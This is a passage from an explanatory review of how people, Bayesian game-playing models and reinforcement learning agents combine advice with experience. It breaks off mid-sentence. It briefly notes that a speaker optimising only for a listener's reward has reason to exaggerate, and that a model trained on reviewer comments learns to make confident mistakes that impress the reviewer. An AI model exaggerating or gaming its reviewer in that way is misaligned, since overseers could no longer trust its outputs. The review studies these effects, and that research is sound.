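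Children's statements to an adult are also an imperfect measure of what they believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, an experimenter told 144 children that the smallest of a set of dolls was the heaviest, and 125 of them agreed. The experimenter then left them alone with the dolls, and 86 children picked up the smallest doll and at least one other, so they could feel that the claim was false. Only 28 of those 86 said so when the experimenter came back and asked whether they wanted to tell anything. The others may still have believed the claim, or may have been too polite or shy to correct an adult.

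### Testimony against frequencies

One look is enough to tell whether a toy is behind the sofa. Statements about causes are often harder to check, because a cause may work only some of the time. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) tested 102 four- and five-year-olds with a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on top of it.

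An adult told each child that one block "almost always" made the machine go and another "almost never" did. She told some children that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew, and others that she had no idea and was guessing. She then left the room, so children had less reason to agree with her out of politeness. Some children immediately chose a block to try. The rest first watched another adult test both blocks, and then said which was better. For one group, the recommended block worked 2 times out of 6 and the other block 2 times out of 3. Each block set off the machine twice, so children had to compare success rates rather than counts. In the second experiment, the recommended block never worked in six tries and the other always did.

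The table shows how many children chose the recommended block.

| What the child saw | Speaker said she knew | Speaker said she was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No test of the blocks | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Recommended 2 of 6, other 2 of 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Recommended 0 of 6, other 6 of 6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

These choices are close to what the ideal learner would do. If the learner starts by treating every success rate as equally likely for each block, nine tests with the mixed results make it about 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) that the block the speaker did not recommend is better. A speaker with a reliability of 0.8 provides odds of 4 to 1 in the other direction, so the two cancel out. A child who thought confident adults are right about four times in five should therefore have been undecided, and the children split 10 to 9. A pure guess leaves the odds from the tests unchanged,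 and 17 of 19 children went with the evidence. In the second experiment, the tests provide odds of more than 3,000 to 1, which would outweigh any reasonable amount of trust in the speaker.

The speaker then returned with two new blocks and told every child that she knew which was better. In the first experiment, only 21 of 38 children chose the block she recommended, compared with all 16 who had heard a confident recommendation and had never seen her contradicted. The children had used uncertain evidence about the blocks to judge the speaker.

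They did so rather crudely. An ideal learner would lose more trust in a speaker whose claim was certainly false than in one whose claim was probably false, but 22 of 32 children accepted the new recommendation in the second experiment, slightly more than in the first. Children also did not distinguish the confident but wrong speaker from the one who admitted she was guessing, although the guesser had shown that she knew the limits of her knowledge. With fewer than 20 children in each group, the experiments could have missed moderate differences of either kind.

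### When the young resist false advice better than adults

In the symbol task, where the experimenter falsely praises one option, children and adolescents relied more on their own outcomes than adults did (Decker et al., 2015). This suggests that resistance to false guidance does not increase steadily with age, even though three-year-olds are very trusting.

The earlier example of a learner with a decision bias shows why a weaker bias can help. After long training, that learner chooses a falsely praised symbol over a better one 41% of the time, compared with 12% for an unbiased learner. If the praise had been true, the bias would have raised correct choices from 88% to 97%. The bias therefore lowers accuracy by 29 percentage points when the advice is wrong and raises it by 9 when the advice is right, so in the long run it improves accuracy overall only if the advice is right more than about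 three times in four. This calculation leaves out the first few trials, when good advice prevents the most mistakes. Those early mistakes are harmless in the symbol task, but a child who ignored advice about mushrooms until outcomes had confirmed it might die from eating a poisonous one.

The difference between age groups could have several causes. Bolenz and colleagues note that the prefrontal cortex, which holds the advice in some accounts of instruction bias, matures later than the regions that learn from reward. They also describe a study in which disappointing outcomes affected learning more in younger people than in older people, which would help younger people abandon a bad option.

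Another possibility is that younger people choose more randomly. Some studies have found that adolescents' choices follow their learned values less strictly than adults' do. In the softmax rule this means a lower β, which also weakens the effect of any fixed bias. With the same bias of 0.33, a learner with β = 5 prefers the praised symbol to an equally good one 84% of the time, and a learner with β = 2 only 66%. The second learner would seem less gullible without having learned any better. More random choice would also lower accuracy on pairs that the advice did not mention, so an experimenter can check for it.

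School-age children do not resist misleading guidance in every task. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) gave children aged four to nine statements of varying reliability to help them search for rewards. Children well past preschool age still sometimes missed rewards because they followed what they heard, particularly when the testimony was uncertain. The symbol task lets participants see many outcomes, and a child with less evidence has more reason to rely on what someone said.

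### Choosing between an instruction and a description

In these experiments the experimenters decided what the speaker would say. In ordinary life speakers choose their own words. The helpful speaker in *How to talk so AI will learn* can send only one message. To choose it, the speaker considers the *horizon*, H, which is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing it:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from a future choice

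The speaker usually sends the most useful message, following the same softmax rule that turns values into choices.

Suppose a mushroom's colour and pattern each add to its value. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A tourist who knows none of this will pick one mushroom from each patch they visit. Each patch contains three of the nine possible kinds. The first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2).

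A tourist who hears an instruction picks the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who hears a description usually picks the mushroom that looks best based on that description. The table shows the expected reward per patch for four truthful messages, with the best message for each horizon in bold.

| Message | This patch | Future patches | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
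| "Take the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | **0.73** | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | **1.28** | 0.47 | **0.87** |

The instruction is best if the tourist will visit only this patch. It is nearly useless on later patches, because two-thirds of patches have no spotted red mushroom. If the tourist will visit four patches, the best message is about green mushrooms, even though the first patch has none.

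To test the model, 99 people played the guide and advised 28 tourists each. Each tourist would visit a patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three unknown patches. Guides built their messages from menus and did not find out what the tourists picked. As the model predicts, guides preferred instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for the rest. More than nine in ten guides used both.

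The human guides were better teachers than the model in that they almost always gave the true values. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward has a reason to exaggerate. In the example, saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 would raise the tourist's reward in the first patch from 0.82 to 0.99, because the tourist would follow the hint more consistently. The experiment didn't pay the guides more for honesty, so they may have thought that being helpful included being accurate.

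### Showing and telling

A teacher can also demonstrate. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with written messages in an online game for pairs. The learner moved around a screen collecting objects, some of which added a point while others subtracted one. The teacher could see which were which but could not move during the round. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed a message or played the round again while the learner watched. At the end, the learner said which of the eight kinds of object were good.

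The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow. In the easiest version, one feature, such as being pink, determined which objects were good. Harder versions combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

Both methods worked for easy rules, but language was better for hard ones. In regression estimates from 208 pairs, the odds of classifying an object correctly were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the easiest rule, 2.3 times for the middle one and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.045). For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and miss the exceptions.

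Language works because it can name the features that matter. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or filling. They had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which are of little use in the next round, when the objects have moved. Language then lost its advantage, and pairs who used it this way scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations, even with the easiest rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because most teachers simply collected as many points as they could, which does not require knowing why an object is good.

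A shared vocabulary also matters outside the game. If a guide warns against mushrooms with a volva, the sac at the base of a death cap's stem, the warning doesn't help a novice who doesn't know the word. The novice could ask what it means, but learners in this game could not ask questions, so a real conversation might preserve more of the advantage of language. A teacher could also combine both methods by holding up a death cap and pointing to its volva.

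### Working out why a speaker chose those words

A listener can use the model of a helpful speaker to infer what the mushrooms are worth, by working out which values would make the speaker's message the best one to send. A helpful guide who says "take the spotted red one" must think that mushroom is better than the others on view, which suggests that spots are good or that blue is bad. The listener can apply this inference to a patch without spotted red mushrooms, where the literal instruction gives no information.

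In *How to talk so AI will learn*, simulated listeners interpreted the 2,772 messages that the guides had written. The literal listener earned 0.79 per future patch, out of a possible 1.75. A listener that assumed every guide was thinking of one patch earned 0.83, and one that assumed four patches earned 0.91. A listener that did not know the guide's horizon and inferred it from the message earned the most, 0.94. It treated an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking mainly of the present patch. Inferring the horizon also helped when the listener went on to learn from its own choices. Over 25 choices, a learner without any message fell 12.1 points short of perfect play, one that took its message literally fell 10.2 short, and one that inferred the horizon fell 9.6 short.

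All of the improvement came from instructions. With descriptions, the listener that inferred the horizon did slightly worse than the literal listener, because it allowed for exaggeration and the guides were not exaggerating. A listener with a mistaken idea of how people talk can therefore learn less than one that interprets them literally.

The model also suggests that the worse a danger is, the more a listener can conclude from a knowledgeable and helpful speaker's failure to mention it. A guide with one message and a long horizon says that green is worth +2 rather than that blue is worth −2, because naming the best colour usually settles the choice, while naming the worst leaves two colours to choose from. A tourist who took the silence about blue to mean that it was harmless would be wrong. But if blue were worth −20, tourists who knew only about green would sometimes pick blue when there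 was no green, and would average about −0.9 per future patch. Those who knew only about blue would average about +0.75, so a helpful guide would warn them about blue instead.

That conclusion holds only for the choices the speaker had in mind. A guide who takes a tourist to one forest for an afternoon has no reason to mention a deadly species that does not grow there. If the tourist later visits another forest alone, the guide's silence about that species is not evidence that it is safe.

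## Video-game experiments: people and a Bayesian model learning from play and advice

Someone starting an unfamiliar video game has to work out a dozen rules at once, including how to win and which objects are deadly, while the children with the blocks and the tourists among the mushrooms had only a few facts to learn. Players can start again after dying, so researchers can measure how many deaths advice prevents.

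### Learning a game without advice

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* that people learn such games by working out the rules and planning with them. In this approach, called *theory-based reinforcement learning*, each hypothesis about a game is a small program that the learner can run as a world model. Their artificial player, EMPA, uses Bayes' rule to find the program that best explains what it has seen, and plans by running that program. It also tries to cause collisions between objects that it has never seen touch.

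Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured square, so nobody could tell a monster from a key by looking. EMPA's learning efficiency, which combined levels won with speed, was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games. A neural network that learned from rewards alone was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, while the network typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

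EMPA could not take advice, so it had to touch each deadly object to learn that it was deadly. Tsividis and colleagues suggested adding this ability, since people learn games faster from written instructions than from play alone.

### Ten games with hidden rules

Colas and colleagues made this addition in *Language and Experience*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They tested people and their model on ten games. The table describes five of the games.

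| Game | How to win | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| beesAndBirds | Touch the green squares | Yellow and orange squares kill the player |
| preconditions | Reach the gold squares | Green squares kill any player who has not collected a white one |
| avoidGeorge | Keep at least one green square until time runs out | A light blue square, George, kills the player and turns green squares purple |
| relational | Push every blue square into a yellow one | The player must make yellow squares out of other colours |
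| plaqueAttack | Destroy the attackers before they take the red and yellow bases | The attackers are fast |

As in the earlier study, the rules are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a simple programming language for such games. A VGDL program lists how each colour of object moves, what happens when two colours collide, which events earn or lose points, and what ends the game. A collision can have one of ten effects, including no effect or one object killing, pushing or transforming the other. Each game has four levels with the same rules but different layouts.

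Even a game with five colours has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules. Before play begins, the model gives simple ones a higher probability. It assigns a 25% chance that any two colours affect each other and a 10% chance that any one colour's disappearance matters for winning or losing.

### Combining play with advice

Colas and colleagues call each complete set of rules a theory, T. The model judges theories by the player's experience, E, and the message the player received, L:

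P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(T) is the prior. P(E | T) is the probability of the observed events if T is true, and P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write that message. The formula has the same structure as the one Ho and Gureckis used for slot machines, but P(L | T) replaces their hand-written hint functions.

To calculate P(E | T), the model replays its own actions under the theory. It sets up the game as it was just before an event and repeats the action it took. It does this 20 times because some objects move at random. If a yellow square moved left in the original game and moves left in 4 of the 20 replays, the probability of that event is 0.2. The model then multiplies the probabilities of all the events it has observed.

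To calculate P(L | T), Colas and colleagues use a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, as the speaker model. They give it an English description of the theory and ask for advice to a new player. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they multiply the probabilities of the words in the message the player received, rather than have the model write its own. Any exact message is extremely improbable, but the method only compares its probability under different theories. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable if the description includes a rule that yellow kills the player.

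Other researchers have also used language models as speaker models. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a person's belief and goal to a language model and asks whether a particular remark is likely, allowing only two answers. Colas and colleagues leave out the speaker's goal because they assume that every adviser is trying to help.

Their method should also draw conclusions from what a message omits. The language model is instructed to list every way in which one object kills or transforms another, so a theory with a deadly orange square should become less probable if the message never mentions orange. This inference is reasonable for advice that the model wrote itself, but people leave out much more. In plaqueAttack, for example, they often did not mention important rules they had discovered, and the model had trouble learning from their messages.

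### Searching with twenty theories

The model cannot check 10²⁰ theories, so it keeps 20 and improves them by trial and error. It repeatedly changes one rule in a theory, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and compares the new version with the old. It always accepts the new version if it is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new version's probability divided by the old one's. Accepting some less probable versions keeps the model from getting stuck on a theory that is better only than similar ones. The model also drops improbable theories and copies probable ones. It does a little of this every 20 time steps, and much more when its character dies or a new colour appears.

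Random changes would rarely find the right rule, so the message also guides the search. The same language model reads the message and answers multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, with "I don't know" as one of the options. The model then suggests changes by averaging these answers with the suggestions it would have made without the message.

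The acceptance rule, as Colas and colleagues write it, omits the standard correction for these uneven suggestions. The message therefore counts twice, once in suggesting a change and again in determining whether to accept it, so the model would give advice somewhat more weight than Bayes' rule justifies.

### Deciding what to try next

The model plans with whichever of its theories is currently most probable. Its possible goals are collisions that it could cause, and each goal has a value made up of two parts. The first is how useful the collision would be: 10 if it helps to win, 8 if it protects something essential, 6 if it makes a useful tool, 2 if it collects a reward, and 0 otherwise. The second is curiosity, which depends on how much the 20 theories disagree about what the collision would do:

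curiosity = 1 − (number of theories that predict the most common outcome) / 20

If 12 theories predict that touching purple does nothing and 8 predict something else, curiosity about purple is 0.4. If all 20 predict the same thing, it is 0. The model picks each goal with probability proportional to its total value.

It then simulates sequences of ten actions under its most probable theory. Each sequence scores up to 1 point for progress towards the goal, plus 100 for winning or minus 100 for losing. Before acting, the model simulates the next three steps ten more times and replans if all ten runs turn out worse than predicted. The penalty for losing and these checks make the model cautious about dangers in its most probable theory, whether it learned of them from play or from a message.

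### A warning about yellow

Suppose the model has just started a game and receives the message "yellow kills you". Under the prior, touching yellow has a 75% chance of doing nothing and a 3% chance of killing the player. The speaker model gives the message a probability of 0.002 if yellow is deadly and 0.00001 if it isn't. These last two numbers are made up, as is the assumption below that an observed event happens in all 20 replays under the right rule and in one of 20 under any other. The table shows how Bayes' rule changes the probabilities.

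| Effect of touching yellow | Before the message | After the message | After also touching yellow and surviving | After also touching yellow and dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 11% | 71% | 1% |
| Kills the player | 3% | 86% | 28% | 99% |
| Something else | 22% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

After the message, about 17 of the 20 theories should contain the rule that yellow kills. The search revises theories by changing one rule at a time. Changing the rule for yellow from "harmless" to "kills" makes a theory 8 times as probable, so the model always accepts that change. It accepts the reverse change only one time in eight.

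If the model chose among the ten collision effects at random, it would suggest "kills" only 10% of the time that it revised this rule. If the language model gives that answer a probability of 90%, the suggestion rate rises to 50%, while the rate for each other effect falls to about 6%. The missing correction would then multiply the odds in favour of the warning by about 9, from 8 to 1 to about 72 to 1. A single harmless touch would no longer outweigh it, but two would. (Copying the more probable theories uses the correct probabilities, so it would undo part of this.)

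The warning also makes the model much less likely to touch yellow. Its curiosity falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Even if it picked yellow as a goal, reaching it would earn at most 1 point, while dying would lose 100. If the warning is true, the model learns about the danger without losing a life.

### How much the advice helped

Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people online and analysed 120 of them, 40 in each of three conditions. One group learned only by playing. The second also received a message from someone in the first group, and the third received one from the model instead. Each person played five of the ten games. Players could reread the message at any time and knew it might contain mistakes. They earned a small bonus for playing well and another if their advice helped the next player.

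According to their instructions, participants had 15 lives in each game, but Colas and colleagues used a limit of ten lives when reporting some of the results. They ran the model 20 times in each condition, with the same messages that people received.

Without advice, the median person solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the model solved all ten. People and the model had trouble with different games. In relational, a quarter of people tried combinations of colours as systematically as the model did, but 40% finished fewer than two of the four levels. In avoidGeorge, which requires quick planning, the median person finished no levels, while the median run of the model finished all four.

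Advice from another person reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. It helped most in games with obscure rules or many dangers. People benefited least in games that depend on fast reactions, because a message can't replace practice with the keys.

Colas and colleagues read all the messages and coded their contents:

| Content | Share of messages |
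|---|---|
| How the game works | 88% |
| How a player can lose | 74% |
| How to win | 64% |
| At least one error | 11% |

Longer messages helped both people and the model more, as did those that explained in detail how to win.

In avoidGeorge, relational, jaws and aliens, players who read a warning about a danger died from it 37% to 67% less often. In relational, players who read about making tools also found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Colas and colleagues assigned messages at random, so these differences were not simply due to the players' skill. But advisers who mention a danger may also write better messages in general, so the warning itself might not explain the whole reduction in deaths. A cleaner test would give two groups the same message, with the warning removed for one group.

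### Advice from people and from the model

The model can also write advice by describing its most probable theory to the language model and passing on the resulting text. One message for preconditions warned that touching green kills a player who has no white resource as protection.

Colas and colleagues scored learning from 0 to 1, based on how many levels a player completed and how few lives the player used. The table shows the average improvement over learning from play alone.

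| Learner | Advice from people | Advice from the model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.04 | 0.088 |

People learned about equally well from human and model advice (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.26). The model learned clearly better from model advice. This isn't surprising, because the same language model wrote and interpreted those messages. Human advice also contained material that VGDL cannot express, such as "take time to look for safe patterns" and a comparison of the orange square to the Terminator.

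To separate the effect of knowledge from that of writing style, Colas and colleagues had the model watch recordings of people's games and write advice based on what it saw. Other copies of the model learned much more from this advice than from the advice people had written. The reported difference, 0.21, is hard to reconcile with the table, where none of the model's gains exceeds 0.09, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

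Colas and colleagues also tested the model without the multiple-choice questions that guide its search, so that the message affected only P(L | T). Its score fell by 0.058 but remained 0.030 above learning from play alone. These two numbers add up to 0.088, which suggests this test used the model's own messages. If so, about two thirds of the benefit came from the questions and one third from the speaker model. The study did not test the questions without the speaker model, so the questions alone might have produced most of the improvement. However, a learner that used only the questions would have no principled way to weigh a message against its own experience.

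The results are weak evidence that people combine advice and experience in a roughly Bayesian way. If people and the model interpreted messages in the same way, the messages that helped people should also have helped the model. The correlations between their gains were positive but small, between 0.16 and 0.24, so differences in one accounted for at most 6% of the variation in the other. Each gain is a noisy measurement from a single game, which would lower the correlation even if the underlying processes were alike. Colas and colleagues also did not compare their model with alternatives that gave advice more or less weight, a comparison that researchers did make for the symbol task.

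### A false warning about a harmless square

In avoidGeorge, players have to protect harmless green squares, but one person and one run of the model received a message warning that the squares were dangerous. Both avoided the squares completely for their first three lives, while other players touched them five times on average over the same period. The person knew that the message might be wrong but did not check. These are only two cases, and Colas and colleagues do not report whether the mistake made either player lose a level.

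The model's behaviour follows from how it handles advice. An adviser's message depends on what the adviser has experienced and what they concluded from it, so a careful listener would have to infer both. Colas and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the adviser's beliefs about the game are the true rules, and their formula therefore has no term for a mistaken adviser.

Including source reliability, r, would provide one:

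P(L | T) = r × P(L | the speaker knows T) + (1 − r) × P(L | the speaker is mistaken)

Because 11% of the messages contained errors, suppose that r is 0.89 and that one in ten mistaken advisers would wrongly believe that green is deadly. With the other numbers from the yellow example, the warning is about 58 times as probable if it is true as if it is false, down from 200 times. The model's belief in the warning falls from 86% to 64%.

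Other models of communication already have similar extensions. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes earlier work in which listeners allow for the speaker's errors, and adds a setting for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive.

But a reliability term alone would not make the model test the warning. At 64%, the rule that green kills would still be in its most probable theory. Its curiosity value for green would rise from 0.15 to 0.35, but it would still predict a loss of 100 points for touching it. This is the hot stove effect again, since the model avoids the only experience that could correct its belief. To test the warning, the planner would need to consider the chance that green is harmless and compare what it could learn with what it could lose. Testing early would often be sensible, since touching a green square loses at most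 one of 15 lives, but ignoring the warning would not be, because most of the warnings were true.

Colas and colleagues compare the false warning to the lesson in Bonawitz and colleagues' toy experiment, which also narrowed what learners explored. They conclude that such models need a way to judge how reliable advice is.

### Messages passed from player to player

A player who dies early in a game can only give incomplete advice, but the next player can add to it. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues studied this with ten chains of eight people. Each person played ten VGDL games with two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. Their bonus depended partly on the next player's success.

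The first players completed nearly 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation added about 1.5 levels on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study by Tsividis and colleagues, who had played alone with unlimited lives. The chains improved about as quickly per life as the individuals did, even though everyone in a chain had to start again from the first level, while someone playing alone could continue from the level where they had died. Games that one group learned slowly were usually slow for the other too (r = 0.87).

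The median message grew from two sentences to six. Early players wrote mostly about dangers, goals and basic rules, and later ones added more general strategies, such as "avoid trapping yourself". Concrete descriptions of the game and concrete instructions predicted the next player's performance about equally well. Admissions of ignorance, such as "No idea", had no clear effect. These are correlations, and better players tended to write more of the helpful kinds of sentence.

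The editable message also protected the chains from bad luck. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished. Players who did badly changed the message less, so most of the earlier advice remained and the next player could often complete the whole game.

Colas and colleagues ran similar chains of ten generations with their model. Two games were so easy that the first generation mastered them. In the other eight, every later generation scored well above the first, by 0.44 to 0.57 on the learning scale. The model nearly solved some games by the second generation.

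Later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones in relational and plaqueAttack. In relational, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a player with only two lives can fail despite knowing all the rules. In plaqueAttack, players can survive either by destroying the attackers or by retaking lost bases. Colas and colleagues suggest that messages describing only one of these strategies may have discouraged later players from exploring the other. Such advice is true but incomplete, so players who follow it see no evidence against it.

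The model's chains also lack some of the protection that editing gave people. Each copy of the model writes a new message from its most probable theory, so anything left out of that theory is lost. The theory may also contain rules that the model never tested. If the model followed the false warning about green squares, it could pass the warning on as fact, and the next player couldn't tell that it was unchecked. Colas and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

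Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six language models on a similar task. Liu built 56 text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent passed on a note of up to 300 characters. The rules could fit in a note of that length. With a note written by Liu's designers, one model reached the goal in 96% of its lives, compared with 0.6% without a note.

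All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four lives. Most of the loss occurred because each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and its own life. Some rules only become apparent when a player compares several lives, and by then the details of the earlier ones had been lost. When the writer could consult the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Asking agents to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

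The contrast with the human chains does not show that people are better at passing on what they learn, because Tessler and colleagues gave each player two lives and let their messages grow longer. Liu found that longer notes helped, because they preserved more of the raw observations.

### Limits of the model and the experiments

The model had advantages over people. It received a list of every object's colour and position, while people had to watch the screen. Colas and colleagues did make it wait between actions to imitate human reaction times. More importantly, they wrote the games in the same language the model uses for its theories, so the true rules were always among the possibilities it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues had already asked whether their approach would work when the true rules are not among those possibilities, but neither study answers this question.

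VGDL is also limited to rules about collisions between pairs of objects, which makes it hard to use for anything much more complex than simple arcade games, according to *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026). A newer system, TheoryCoder, uses a language model to write its theories in Python, a general programming language. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) keeps VGDL but uses language models to write the rules directly from recordings of play.

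A more flexible language would make the search harder. The model already needed between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics processor to play one game, while the median participant finished the whole five-game session in 49 minutes.

There is especially little evidence about bad advice. If all 40 people in the first group wrote a message for each of their five games, about 22 of the 200 messages (11%) contained errors, and Colas and colleagues describe the effects of only one in detail. The errors were honest mistakes by people who wanted the next player to do well. The experiments do not show how people or the model would respond to an adviser who was often wrong or who lied.

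Colas and colleagues also compared their model with a simple agent that used LLaMA-3.1-70B to choose every action and keep notes. Without advice, this agent never completed more than one level of any game, and messages from people did not significantly improve its results. The comparison shows how much the explicit theories and the planner added to that 2024 language model. It is only weak evidence about newer language model agents, some of which can learn unfamiliar games without help.

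## Simulations of reinforcement learning agents that use language

The video-game model that Colas and colleagues built stores each rule explicitly, so it has an obvious place to put a message like "yellow kills you". Most reinforcement learning agents are neural networks, which store what they learn in millions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule about yellow. Designers therefore have to decide where in the learning process to use language.

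### Five places for language

| Entry point | What the words change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent takes in before it acts | A rulebook shown beside the game |
| Reward | How good an outcome counts as being | A review converted into a score |
| Exploration | Which actions the agent tries | Trying "go up" more often on ladders |
| World model | What the agent predicts will happen | "The plates are in the kitchen" |
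| Feedback on finished attempts | Which answers the agent learns to repeat | "Your second step is wrong" |

The choice affects how long bad guidance does harm. A false sentence in the observation stops affecting a trained agent as soon as someone deletes it, but a false reward changes the agent's weights, so its effect continues after the words that produced it are gone.

### From programmed advice to agents that read

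Maclin and Shavlik's agents, among the first to take advice, received it in a simple programming language rather than English. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996) developed the method, which they had introduced in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. A person watched the agent and occasionally made suggestions, written as small programs. The system inserted these into the network that estimated how good each action was, and later experience refined them. Good advice increased reward whenever it was given during training. Torrey, Walker and colleagues turned what an agent had learned in one task into advice for a related task. The agent could refine or discard this advice after trying it.

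Other researchers gave agents ordinary text. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), by Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, used the 2,083-sentence official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. The agent simulated 500 continuations of the game at each step to estimate which move was best.

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) tests agents in a game, Read to Fight Monsters, where reading is essential. The rules change from game to game, so memorising them doesn't help. For example, the agent might have to "defeat the Order of the Forest". A document lists which monsters belong to that team and which weapons beat which kinds of monster. The agent has to work out that the fire goblin on the map is its target and that a "fanatical" sword beats fire, then fetch the sword before it attacks.

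Here language enters through the observation. The network describes each part of the map with numbers called features, and the text adjusts them:

adjusted feature = max(0, (1 + γ) × feature + β)

The network calculates γ and β from the text. If β is 0, a γ of 1 doubles a feature and a γ of −1 sets it to zero, so the right document can make fanatical swords stand out. A matching calculation lets the map influence how the network uses the text.

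The agent trained on 100 million frames of the simplest version and 50 million of each of three harder versions. With rules it had never seen, it won 83% of games in the simplest version but only 43% to 55% in the full game, depending on map size. People could win the full game consistently.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, put language into the world model. They argued that it is hard to learn actions directly from words, because the right response to "I put the bowls away" depends on whether the agent is tidying up or serving dinner. Either way, the sentence helps predict what is in the cupboard. Their agent, Dynalang, receives one video frame and one piece of text at a time, compresses them into a single representation, and learns to predict the next one. Its prediction loss, which training tries to reduce, is

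0.5 × max(1, D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones. The agent then learns to act by practising in sequences that its world model imagines.

Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang in a simulated house, where it received hints about where objects were, how to open the bins, and when to turn around. All three kinds of hint improved its score. R2D2, an agent that learned actions directly from the words, did worse as the hints became more varied. Each result comes from only two training runs.

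*World Models* (2026) describes several later systems. One robot learned to follow language although fewer than 1% of its training examples had verbal labels. In other systems, a large language model serves as the world model and predicts in words what an action will do.

### Why a single new message was not enough

Dynalang knew no English when it started training in the simulated house. It learned what "bottle" meant because it often saw a bottle after receiving the word. This took 50 million steps, or about half a million episodes of 100 steps each. It would have learned almost nothing from a message in unfamiliar words.

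Once trained, such agents could use a new text immediately if it resembled the texts they had trained on. Zhong and colleagues' agent read a new document in every game, but the documents used a limited vocabulary and fixed sentence patterns, and the agent had learned their meaning from winning and losing games. The people in the video-game experiments needed only one message because they already knew what "avoid" and "kill" meant.

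Lin and colleagues tried to give Dynalang some of this knowledge in advance. Before it played a game with written manuals, they trained it on two million short stories, with no images, actions or rewards. It then learned the game better than a version that used word representations from an existing language model. Large language models learn from far more text before they act, so researchers can now study what an agent does with one new piece of feedback.

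### Turning comments into rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and converting a comment into a number loses information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two reviews that might both become a score of 0.8. One calls an answer correct but redundant, and the other calls an answer compact but full of typos.

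One way to define a reward from words is to ask how likely an answer is to receive a particular comment:

reward = log P(praise | task, answer)

Luo and colleagues show that a model that maximises this reward, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour, ends up following Bayes' rule:

P(answer | task, praise) ∝ P(answer | task) × P(praise | task, answer)

The prior is the distribution of programs the model usually writes, and the likelihood is the probability that a reviewer would make a given comment about each program. Suppose a model writes slow programs 80% of the time and fast ones 20% of the time, and a reviewer would call 10% of the slow programs and 70% of the fast ones efficient. Conditioned on the comment "efficient", the model should write fast programs 64% of the time.

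Luo and colleagues train a language model on examples in which a reviewer's comment comes first and the answer that earned it comes second. They do this because nobody can calculate exactly how likely a human reviewer is to write a given comment. A user can later ask the model for an answer that deserves a particular comment. In pilot experiments, this matched or outperformed strong methods based on numerical rewards. But the model learns what the reviewer praises, so it will learn to make confident mistakes if they impress the reviewer.

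### Learning from corrected answers

A language model can often fix its answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model to give the corrected answer without needing the critique:

1. The model answers a problem, x₀.
2. A judge, which is another language model, writes a critique.
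3. The model reads the problem, its answer and the critique, and writes a corrected answer, y₁.
4. Training changes how likely the model is to write y₁ when it sees only x₀.

The change in the model's weights follows the average of

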